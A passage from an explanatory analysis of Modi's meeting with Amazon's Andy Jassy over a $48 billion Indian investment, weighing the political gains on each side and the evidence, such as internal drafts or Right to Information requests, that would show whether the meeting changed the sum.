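The emphasis on AI probably also helped. India's small shopkeepers dislike Amazon, and many support Modi's party. Data centres don't take customers from shops, so Modi can celebrate them more safely than another hundred delivery stations. The official summary of the 2023 meeting was mostly about e-commerce and logistics, but in his 2026 post Modi mentioned neither and wrote about opportunities for young people.

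Jassy got a public endorsement from Modi, which may help Amazon with lower-level officials. When they handle a permit or a complaint, they will know that the prime minister has welcomed the project. The endorsement could be particularly useful in Maharashtra, where Modi's party leads the government and residents of Thane are trying to stop a data centre. It doesn't guarantee officials' support, though, as members of the state's ruling coalition have criticised the new data centres.

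Modi also took some risk, since he will look foolish if Amazon spends much less than $48 billion. But Amazon has until the end of 2030 to spend it, so any shortfall won't be certain until after India's next general election.

### What would show that the meeting changed the sum

The best evidence of Modi's influence would be Amazon's internal plans from before the visit. If a draft from early June already included the $48 billion, the meeting added nothing. If the draft had $43 billion and Amazon raised it after a call from the prime minister's office, Modi could fairly claim credit for the other $5 billion. Companies seldom publish such documents, although they sometimes come out in lawsuits or executives' memoirs.

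A clear statement from someone involved would also help establish Modi's part, especially if others could check its details. Jassy could say that Modi asked Amazon to invest more, or an Indian official could describe what the government offered in return. Evidence that the government promised electricity for a particular site and Amazon then expanded its plan there would be much more convincing than further mutual praise.

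Indian citizens can ask for official papers on the meeting under the Right to Information Act, a 2005 law that covers the prime minister's office. The office can withhold commercial secrets, but even a list of the subjects officials prepared for Modi would show whether tax was among them. It might also show whether his staff already knew the $48 billion figure when they arranged the meeting.
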